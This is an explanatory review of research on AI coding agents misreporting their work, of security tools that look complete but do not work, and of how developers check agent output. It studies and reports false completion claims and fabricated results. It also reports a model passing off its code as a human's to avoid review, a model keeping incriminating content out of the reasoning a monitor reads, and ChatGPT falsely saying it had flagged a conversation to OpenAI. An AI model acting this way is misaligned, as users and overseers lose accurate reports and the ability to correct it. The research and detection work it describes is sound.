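In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and 14,789 were ones developers had exported using another tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, then rejected nearly half in a second pass because the evidence did not support them. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% to be genuine.

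The agent misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Only ignoring an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In one session, the developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished and working. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

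Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but the share that involved inaccurate self-reports rose. This does not show that agents made more false reports, because the share would also rise if complaints about broken code fell faster than complaints about false reports.

The later months also include more sessions with command-line agents, where false reports make up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% for agents built into code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share of false reports rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. They suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it with session logs.

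### Claims that agents later admitted were wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined these false reports more closely in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They started with 1,221 that Tang and colleagues had identified, and kept those in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. This left 395 claims. They classified 339 of them and excluded the other 56 because the records were too incomplete to determine what was wrong.

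| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the changes had gone to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", when the saved output showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A guess about why an audio player was silent, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

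The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category.

In one case, an agent overstated its fix for a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but the routine it called did nothing. It discarded every chunk of SQL, the language of database commands, because each chunk began with a comment.

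In another session, the agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main project instead of the branch the pull request tracked, which was in the contributor's own copy. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

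A third case involves something closer to a safety tool. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". The search page always sent a limit of 100, which overrode the new default. A user who did not know this could have mistaken the first 100 findings for the full list.

All three agents had done real work, and in the pull-request case the tests had passed. Yang and colleagues conclude that evidence that work succeeded does not prove that the report about it is accurate.

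The 69.3% figure covers only claims that a developer noticed and an agent admitted were wrong. Overstated success is fairly easy to notice, because the developer tries the feature and it fails. Developers may not challenge a wrong explanation of why something broke if the repair works. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those counted here.

### What it took to correct them

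Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the first inaccurate report to the last step in dealing with it. On average, this took 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases pull the averages up. In the slowest tenth of cases, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes.

These figures include time the agent spent finishing or repairing the work, which it would have needed even after an honest report, so they do not isolate the time lost to the false claim. They also leave out the gaps between the agent's output and the developer's next message, when the developer may have been reading, testing or waiting for something else.

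Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of 849 messages from these cases, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Some of this difference arises because the researchers selected cases in which a user had objected. Without the first objections, the figure was 30.71%, still well above that of the comparison group. But the software was often still broken at that point, so users may have been annoyed about the fault rather than the false report.

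### Unfaithful claims in a random sample

Admitted mistakes cannot show how common unfaithful claims are, so Yang and colleagues also randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one complete report from each where possible. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the earlier records, and another checked the labels.

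Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

The label "unfaithful" covers both false claims and claims that go further than the records support, but the researchers did not apply it merely because the agent had run no test. Some of the unfaithful claims are minor. For example, one report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, when the page had a "Load more" button.

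With 435 reports, chance could move the 37% figure by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. The true share in these reports could also be higher, because the researchers could not settle some claims and may have overlooked others. They present the figure as describing their sample, not SWE-chat as a whole. Each session contributed only one report, however many it contained, so reports from long sessions are underrepresented.

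### Checking a report against the records

Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, to find unfaithful claims automatically. It uses GPT-6 Astra and works in three steps:

1. It reads the report and picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict.
2. It compares each claim with the agent's earlier messages, commands and results. The four categories of unfaithful claim guide the comparison. For a claim of success, for instance, it checks how much of the task the work covered.
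3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the evidence and its reasons.

FaithDetector has no access to anything that happened after the report, so a developer's later complaint cannot reveal the answer. The researchers compared it with a baseline that used the same model and records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Precision: share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | Recall: share of unfaithful claims that it flagged |
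|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% |

The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that about 484 of them (21%) were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 421 of these and missed 63. It also wrongly flagged about 42 of the 1,872 faithful claims. It caught the "infinite scroll" claim, which the baseline missed.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`, a file that lists the exact package versions a project uses. It flagged the claim because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file was there. The researchers accepted the claim because the records showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and npm normally creates this file.

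False alarms would make up a larger share of FaithDetector's warnings for an agent that made fewer unfaithful claims. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, most of its warnings would be wrong. Among 1,000 claims, it would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag about 22. The published precision also depends on the researchers' own labels, and they acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors.

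This kind of checker could catch some safety tools that look complete but do not work. In the shutdown guard described earlier, the record of the agent's file edits would show that `stop_agent` is empty, which contradicts any claim that the guard can stop an agent. The records might not show that the package `agent_truth_monitor` does not exist, unless they include a registry lookup or a failed install command.

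### Failures in developers' own use

AI companies also see these failures when their own staff use the models. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 gives examples of how the model falls short of human researchers. Mythos 5 reported that a production release was healthy without checking it enough, and said it had tested work end to end when it had not. It also concluded that it had found a security issue, based on a test it had not run, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

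The security case at least gave someone a reason to investigate, unlike a clean result from a test that never ran. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so they do not show how often each happens.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case from internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, which was knowingly false according to OpenAI's monitor. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the known answer instead of calculating it from the integral, which makes the script hollow code.

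OpenAI also estimates how a new model will behave by simulating its use. The model writes the final turn of past conversations, and a monitor labels any misconduct. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented the completion of its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In coding sessions at OpenAI, however, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that were seriously unwanted, and OpenAI saw instances of fabricated research results.

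OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged low-severity misconduct in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Overstated confidence and exaggerated success are typical examples, but the figures also include other misconduct, such as searching for credentials, so they are not rates of false reporting. In a separate test designed to tempt models to misrepresent their coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as Astra.

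Astra is probably more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the simulation may exaggerate the difference. The monitor judges misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The coding test was also limited because OpenAI ran it without the standard instructions that discourage deception in its products.

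### Why field rates and test rates differ

In Anthropic's code-summary test, Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of reports. These results don't conflict, because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.24% |
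| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims (calculated from the detector's results) | Claims in the detector test | About 21% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | Episodes with a developer's objection | 22.58% |
| Anthropic's code-summary test | Answers from Opus 4.8 that did not disclose the failure | Requests to summarise failed work | 3.7% |

An agent's summary might openly report a failed test but describe a "Load more" button as infinite scroll. It would pass Anthropic's test because it discloses the failure, but Yang and colleagues' study would count it as unfaithful because of the scrolling claim. A report in the field study can fail on any of several claims, since the detector test had nearly six claims per report.

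Counting whole reports does not explain the entire gap, because about 21% of individual claims were still unfaithful. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real improvement in the models. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used date from January to April 2026, before Opus 4.8, and Yang and colleagues cite the dataset's first release, from the same period. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses in those sessions, but the versions varied, and Anthropic's test found large differences between versions.

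Anthropic's transcripts are also fairly short, and all of them contain a failure. Real sessions can be long, and many contain no failure for the agent to hide.

Two studies of the same sessions can produce very different rates. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Transluce looked for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work seem better, more complete or more verified than the evidence supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. One example in Transluce's rules is an agent reporting that a login check is enforced when the record shows it is not.

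In one severe case, a planning tool that was supposed to ask the user questions was broken, and all 16 of the agent's attempts to use it returned blank answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. A mislabelled "Load more" button probably wouldn't count as severe overselling, which is how 37% of reports can contain an unfaithful claim while fewer than 2% of sessions contain severe overselling.

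None of these rates measures how likely an agent is to misreport a safety tool. The 37% includes trivial errors, while the 1.8% leaves out many errors that would matter to the user. Yang and colleagues' count and Anthropic's classifier for contradictory reports can both miss omissions, such as an empty function that the agent never mentions in its report.

### What session records cannot show

Records can show that a claim was wrong, but they often don't show why the agent made it. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. An agent that wrongly calls a task complete may have misread a test result, forgotten a requirement or known the claim was false, and the report can look the same in all three cases.

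Transluce treats an agent's written reasoning as strong evidence when it records that a check never happened but the agent reports that it did. But many logs contain no reasoning, and a model does not always write down what influenced it. An admission after a complaint is weak evidence about motive, because the agent may only be giving a plausible explanation of its mistake.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the agent forgot a requirement, a checklist or better records may help. If it learned in training to claim success, the developer has to change the training. Telling these causes apart requires experiments that replay the same task with one thing changed, which can't be done from the logs alone because they don't preserve the full working environment.

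Studies based on complaints also miss every false claim nobody noticed. The developer with the missing database tables found the problem because the server kept producing errors. A monitor that silently did nothing would have given the developer no reason to complain, so false claims about such tools are probably underrepresented in Tang and colleagues' episodes and Yang and colleagues' admitted cases. The random sample does not depend on complaints, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many of its 435 reports concerned safety tools.

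## Cases from security and safety work

Users seldom notice silent failures, so people outside the project found most of the known cases by reading or testing the code.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found a small, harmless case of code that looks complete but does not work. In work up to November 2025, the group built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. One application was a journal with a button that was meant to give each entry a short AI-written title. The feature needed an API key for an outside service, but the coding agent put in a placeholder instead of asking for a real key. The request failed, and the user saw a fixed reply, "Today was a good day…".

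Someone who had written about a funeral would notice the fault, but someone who had enjoyed the day might not. A malware scanner built the same way could return "No threats found", which is the right answer for most files. In another version of the journal fault, the agent's code hid the error but left "Generating…" on the screen, which is better because the user can see that something is wrong.

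### Tools that could not detect React2Shell

On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, released a fix for React2Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, and website owners urgently needed to know whether their servers were vulnerable. They could check by running a scanner or a proof of concept, a program that demonstrates a flaw by using it.

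Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, initially kept the genuine proof of concept private to give people time to install the fix. Others quickly published their own on GitHub. Within hours, Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that many of these were not genuine. Those worked only on a server whose developer had deliberately let visitors run dangerous commands, which is unsafe even without the flaw. Some publications and vulnerability databases had already referred to them.

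Miggo, a security company, found that these programs had appeared to work because they came with an example server deliberately set up to be vulnerable. When Miggo ran one against ordinary applications, nothing happened. Miggo blamed AI for the invalid programs, but its researchers had also misread the fix at first, because React's developers had placed it among about 700 lines of other changes.

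A website owner can mistake a broken test for evidence that a server is patched, because both give the same result. Davidson worried that the invalid programs would lead people to miss vulnerable systems. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* also warns that fake scanners can report a vulnerable server as "not vulnerable". Some fake tools also steal passwords and keys, so running one can be as risky as installing a slopsquatted package.

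In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, Jacob Baines of VulnCheck reports that the company, which reviews public exploits by hand, had approved 128 React2Shell exploits as usable and blocked 127 by noon on 10 December. The first wave was almost entirely useless AI output, and the quality improved only after somebody published a working program on the afternoon of 4 December. Trend Micro identified about 145 exploits and found that most did not trigger the flaw. The two companies may have used different collections and criteria, so their results need not match.

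When half the tools are broken, a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a server is vulnerable and picks one of VulnCheck's 255 tools at random. Assume that the approved tools always detect the flaw and the blocked ones never do. A clean result lowers the chance that the server is vulnerable only to about 33%. If 95% of the tools were broken, as may have been true on the first day, the chance would still be about 49%. A second clean result helps only if the second tool is independent of the first, which it may not be, since Miggo found about a dozen copies of one invalid program.

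A genuine scanner can also give misleading results. Davidson praised the scanner from the security company Assetnote, but noted that some hosting providers had added their own protections, so a server running a vulnerable version might be safe in practice. Davidson advised anyone in doubt to install the fix.

The harm to defenders is uncertain. Davidson and Trend Micro warned that people might wrongly believe they were safe, but neither named an organisation that had left a server unpatched for this reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that attackers also used the broken programs, and that Amazon's cloud division saw many failed attempts that filled server logs and could have hidden more sophisticated attacks.

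The same problem had already affected people who write detection rules, which security systems use to recognize attacks. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) describes two doubtful exploits for Cisco products that h0wdy, a researcher at the security company GreyNoise, encountered within two days. Both targeted a different part of the product from the one in the original research. The company behind that research confirmed that one of them would not work.

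A careful engineer who based a rule on such a program would watch the wrong place and miss a real attack. h0wdy avoided this by checking with other researchers, and estimated that it could otherwise have taken a full day. The article's example of a faulty rule is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that anyone used one.

### Invented flaws in curl

The curl project makes a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that the program has about 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty to pay people for reporting security flaws. It paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

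In 2025, AI-written reports overwhelmed the scheme. A summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes reports with invented vulnerabilities and made-up function names. Others treated any use of `strcpy` as a flaw, though it is a real function for copying text that is unsafe if used carelessly. The reports were long and elaborate, and the maintainers had to check each one by hand.

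A report of a flaw that does not exist wastes an expert's time, but the expert discovers that it is wrong, whereas a silent failure goes unnoticed.

Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that this worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting they had used it. Banning people had little effect because they could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne, which had hosted the bounty, to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

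The reports that followed were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes low-quality AI submissions as no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The table combines figures from Stenberg's posts, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Reports, with 2024 set at 100 | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities on the same scale |
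|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | About 15% | About 15 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | Below 5% | Fewer than 13 |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

In 2025 the maintainers therefore read more than twice as many reports as in 2024 but probably found fewer real vulnerabilities. In 2026 the number of real vulnerabilities rose to at least four times the 2024 level.

When asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer omits that the bounty had ended a month earlier, which may have discouraged people who were only after the money. But removing a reward cannot explain why people found several times as many real flaws. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. Better tools are probably the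 main reason.

HackerOne figures showed that reports to curl rose sharply that year, while comparable projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no meaningful increase. Stenberg suspects that the prospect of payment explains much of the increase at curl, but does not know why curl was affected more than the others.

Good reports also burden maintainers. In *The pressure*, a later post from 2026, Stenberg describes receiving more than one a day and spending almost all working hours on them. The project had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a single release, although all those found in recent years had been of low or medium severity. The maintainers now have too many real problems to fix, which is exhausting but makes curl safer.

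### Access controls that let everyone in

Matt Schlicht built Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI and letting it write the code. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, Schlicht wrote none of the code himself.

The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code sent to each visitor's browser included a database key. This is normal for Supabase, the database service Moltbook used, because the database is supposed to have its own rules about which records each visitor may see or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so the key gave access to everything.

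The exposed data included 1.5 million access codes for AI agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. An attacker could have used the codes to impersonate the agents. Wiz reported the problem to Moltbook and helped fix it. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

A social network can look normal without these rules because its pages request only the data the member is supposed to see. But if someone bypasses the pages and requests another member's messages directly from the database, the database returns them.

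An education app hosted on Lovable, a vibe-coding platform, had a login check that worked backwards. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the app gave full access to anonymous visitors and blocked people who had logged in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found this flaw and 15 others in February 2026, after Lovable had featured the app on its website. Lovable held that users are responsible for fixing security problems before they publish, according to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*.

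Like the uncalled permission check described earlier, the reversed check may be easy to repair, but it protects nothing until somebody does.

In January 2026, the internet company Cloudflare published a case in which the missing part was visible in the code. Matrix is an open messaging standard, and a Matrix homeserver stores its users' messages and checks who may do what. In *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*, an engineer described moving the core of a homeserver, including its authorisation and cryptographic checks, to Cloudflare's platform. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the project's GitHub description initially called it "production-grade".

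Jade Ellis, a Matrix developer, read the code for Cloudflare's Matrix homeserver and found that it did not do the core things that make Matrix secure. *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* (2026) quotes a comment that describes the code as littered with notes such as "TODO: Check authorisation". InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* (2026) reports that Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, welcomed Cloudflare's interest but thought its post had "severely overclaimed the scope of the project". Cloudflare then added a note to the post saying that it described a proof of concept and a personal project.

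The main known harm was to Cloudflare's reputation. The TODO notes were accurate, and the code would have been an acceptable draft if the post had mentioned them. Somebody who uses AI to try out an unfamiliar standard may not know which of the AI's claims to check, so the assistant should have included those notes in its description of the project.

### Allan Brooks and ChronoCrack

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next few days, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), the chatbot encouraged him to develop a new kind of mathematics and suggested applying it to cryptography. It helped him write and run Python code and promised him that he needed no experience. Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell what the code was doing.

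ChatGPT then told Brooks that they had broken modern encryption with a system they called ChronoCrack. At the chatbot's urging, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptography experts across North America. Warning them would have been responsible if the claim had been true.

Brooks asked many times whether the work was real. On 13 May he asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it replied that it was not. He also asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which answered that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he asked Gemini a neutral, hypothetical question about how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0% and replied that ChatGPT had not run the tests it claimed to have passed. Brooks passed the objections back and forth between the two chatbots until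 ChatGPT acknowledged that the results were not real.

Gemini's second answer was right, but it was weak evidence either way because Gemini had given an encouraging answer days earlier. A better test would be to have somebody else encrypt a message with a secret key and see whether ChronoCrack could read it. One cryptography expert sent Brooks some puzzles to solve, then stopped replying. Brooks could not easily have designed such a test without training, but ChatGPT could have proposed one before telling him to contact the authorities.

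Brooks also asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it had, and that "someone real" was reviewing the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune's Chinese edition that Adler found ChatGPT had falsely claimed several times to have flagged the conversation to OpenAI. This may be the more serious false claim for safety, because a person who believes that help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. Brooks sent OpenAI a complaint himself, and a support worker replied that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

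The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks lost sleep and holiday time, gave less attention to his work and children, and lost standing with the experts he had contacted. He is now suing OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) describes another man, James from New York State, who had strange encounters with ChatGPT around the same time.

### Tests that could have failed

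Some of these demonstrations could not fail because the same source supplied both the tool and the evidence that it worked. The invalid React2Shell programs attacked a server written by the same people who wrote the programs. ChatGPT produced ChronoCrack and also reported its test results. An independent tester can avoid this by choosing an input that the tool should catch or handle and deciding beforehand what counts as success.

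| Tool or feature | Test input | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| React2Shell scanner | A server known to be unpatched | Reports that it is vulnerable |
| Moltbook's database | A request for another member's private messages | Refuses |
| Login check in the education app | A visitor who has not logged in | Refuses |
| ChronoCrack | A message that somebody else encrypted with a secret key | Recovers the message |
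| Journal titles | An entry about a bad day | Gives a title that fits |

The first three tests also need a harmless counterpart, such as a patched server for the scanner. In the education app, even a test with a legitimate user could have exposed the fault, because the app locked those users out.

Outsiders found most of the faults, but developers may find many of their own that are never published. A developer who discovers an empty permission check before release usually fixes it without telling anyone, while a security company has good reason to publish what it finds. Published cases also favour faults that are easy to see from outside, because anyone can test a public website but only the owner can test a monitor on a private network.

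These cases cannot show how common it is for safety tools to look complete but not work. Researchers also often cannot prove that AI wrote a program. h0wdy and hrbrmstr look for signs such as polished documentation with little evidence of testing, but a careless person's work could show the same signs.

Larger counts exist, but they measure other things. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports critical flaws in 170 of 1,645 apps built on Lovable, or about 10%. Some of those apps may have had working access controls and a different flaw. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with four AI tools or hosting services, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Many of the rest may have been public on purpose. Some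 of the tools made new apps public by default, so private data could leak even when the code did what its author had asked for.

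## Studies of how far users trust and check the code

Users could catch code that only looks complete by reading it, running it or questioning the assistant's account of it. Researchers have studied all three habits, but none of the studies described here measured how many people noticed that a safety tool did nothing. The closest evidence comes from experiments with insecure code and ordinary mistakes, and from what developers say about checking an agent's work.

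### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for five short security-related programming tasks. Of these participants, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the share of answers that the researchers rated fully secure.

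| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The paper's summary calls the assisted code significantly less secure, which slightly overstates the result. Some differences were statistically significant on their own, but the effect across all five tasks, after allowing for experience, narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person's answer moves its percentages by about seven points.

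The file task most resembles a safety tool. The function had to refuse any file outside a folder called `/safedir`, but the assistant often wrote one that checked only whether the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets` passes this check, but it leads outside the folder because `..` means "go up one folder". One participant asked the assistant for the restriction, received this check and submitted it. Testing the function with one ordinary file inside the folder and one outside would have given the right result both times.

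On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the file task, assistant users with insecure answers gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers, although the secure group had only about four people.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reported a more reassuring result. The study gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the assistant as safe enough if it raised the number of severe bugs per line by no more than 10%. The data supported the conclusion that the assistant met this limit for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result fell just short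 of statistical significance for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

The 10% is therefore a tolerance limit, not a measured increase. The assisted group averaged up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line, but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09). Students in that group wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's code was about as faulty as their own.

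Programming language probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Anyone can easily make memory mistakes in C, and Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their C task. Their other tasks depended on knowing about a particular danger, such as `..` in a path, which people without an assistant sometimes discovered while searching the web. Sandoval and colleagues' students also had more time, tests and shorter suggestions. Both experiments used models from 2022, so their bug rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but people's tendency to accept plausible code may have changed less.

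### Trust, reliance and good reasons

Surveys measure whether developers say they trust a tool, not whether they rely on it or have good reason to trust it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which nearly half of developers said they did not trust the output of AI coding tools, and two-thirds said that half-finished solutions left them with more debugging.

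Researchers can observe reliance directly in experiments. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) divided 30 professional developers into three groups of ten. One group used a ChatGPT-like tool that the researchers had manipulated to suggest insecure code, and its members were more likely to include such code in their work. Whether trust is justified depends on the quality of the code and the user's evidence for it. Perry and colleagues, for example, collected high trust ratings from people whose answers were insecure, so that trust was not justified.

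People can also rely on a tool they say they distrust. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students and 80 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords. Participants worried that the AI's security advice might be outdated or contain vulnerabilities, yet they frequently copied and pasted its code. An explicit instruction to store the passwords securely improved the freelancers' results, including when they were also told to use AI.

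Knowing about a danger does not seem to be enough to make developers guard against it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professionals about security and then gave them a coding task, and most did not address security in it. A survey that finds widespread distrust is therefore poor evidence that developers check what they install.

### Checking the work of coding agents

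A coding agent can change dozens of files before anyone reviews them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026 about how they keep up with an agent's work. To review code, 63% compared it with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff, which shows every line that changed. Only 38% relied on automated tests, and 12% asked another AI tool.

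About half of respondents (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. 41% said that agents often claimed to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

Developers who read code carefully were not clearly more careful about the agent's other actions, such as running commands or changing settings. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, which is too close to show a real difference. An agent that turned off a firewall while building a scanner might leave no trace in the scanner's code, so even a thorough code review could miss it.

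Developers with the most reason to check agents' actions closely were no more likely to do so. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents. For most types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also gave approval without close review more often than the others did.

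These are people's own accounts of their habits, and the sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because they suspected that people had rushed through the rest. People may well check code less thoroughly than they report.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and many skimmed afterwards. One developer would read the agent's final summary of its changes and conclude that it "did the right thing based on what it said". Checking the summary this way can reveal a contradiction in it, but not an empty function that the summary doesn't mention.

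Several developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. When Sandoval and colleagues marked their students' work, they found that unwritten functions could pass some of the tests, because each of these functions returned a failure code and those tests expected a failure. The researchers had to add a rule that the student must have changed the code.

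Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence makes sense if the agents make different mistakes, but all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names.

One of the 17, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), only 16% of developers' prompts asked the agent to run tests and 11% asked it to explain its changes, but the developers did much of the testing and debugging themselves.

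### Whether warnings send people to the right place

A warning can fail because people ignore it, or because it makes them doubt everything without helping them find the fault. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested warnings on a password-storage task with 76 freelance developers. Most of them used an assistant manipulated to recommend MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easy to crack. Of those the researchers warned about insecure recommendations, 32% still accepted weak code. They believed, often confidently, that it was secure.

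The 32% shows that a user can receive a warning and still hold the mistaken belief. It does not measure how much the warning helped, because that depends on how many people would have accepted the code without it.

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) found 69 developer conversations in which ChatGPT brought up security without being asked. In 14 of them, the user asked more about it. In one, ChatGPT recommended a safer way to build a database query, and the user asked it to rewrite the code that way. Most of the mentions were broad, such as a reminder to keep privacy and security in mind, and gave the user nothing specific to check. Some users may have acted on the advice without replying.

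Wording that expresses uncertainty may also help. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which such wording reduced overreliance on AI answers. However, a programmer who relies less on an answer still has to find the faulty line.

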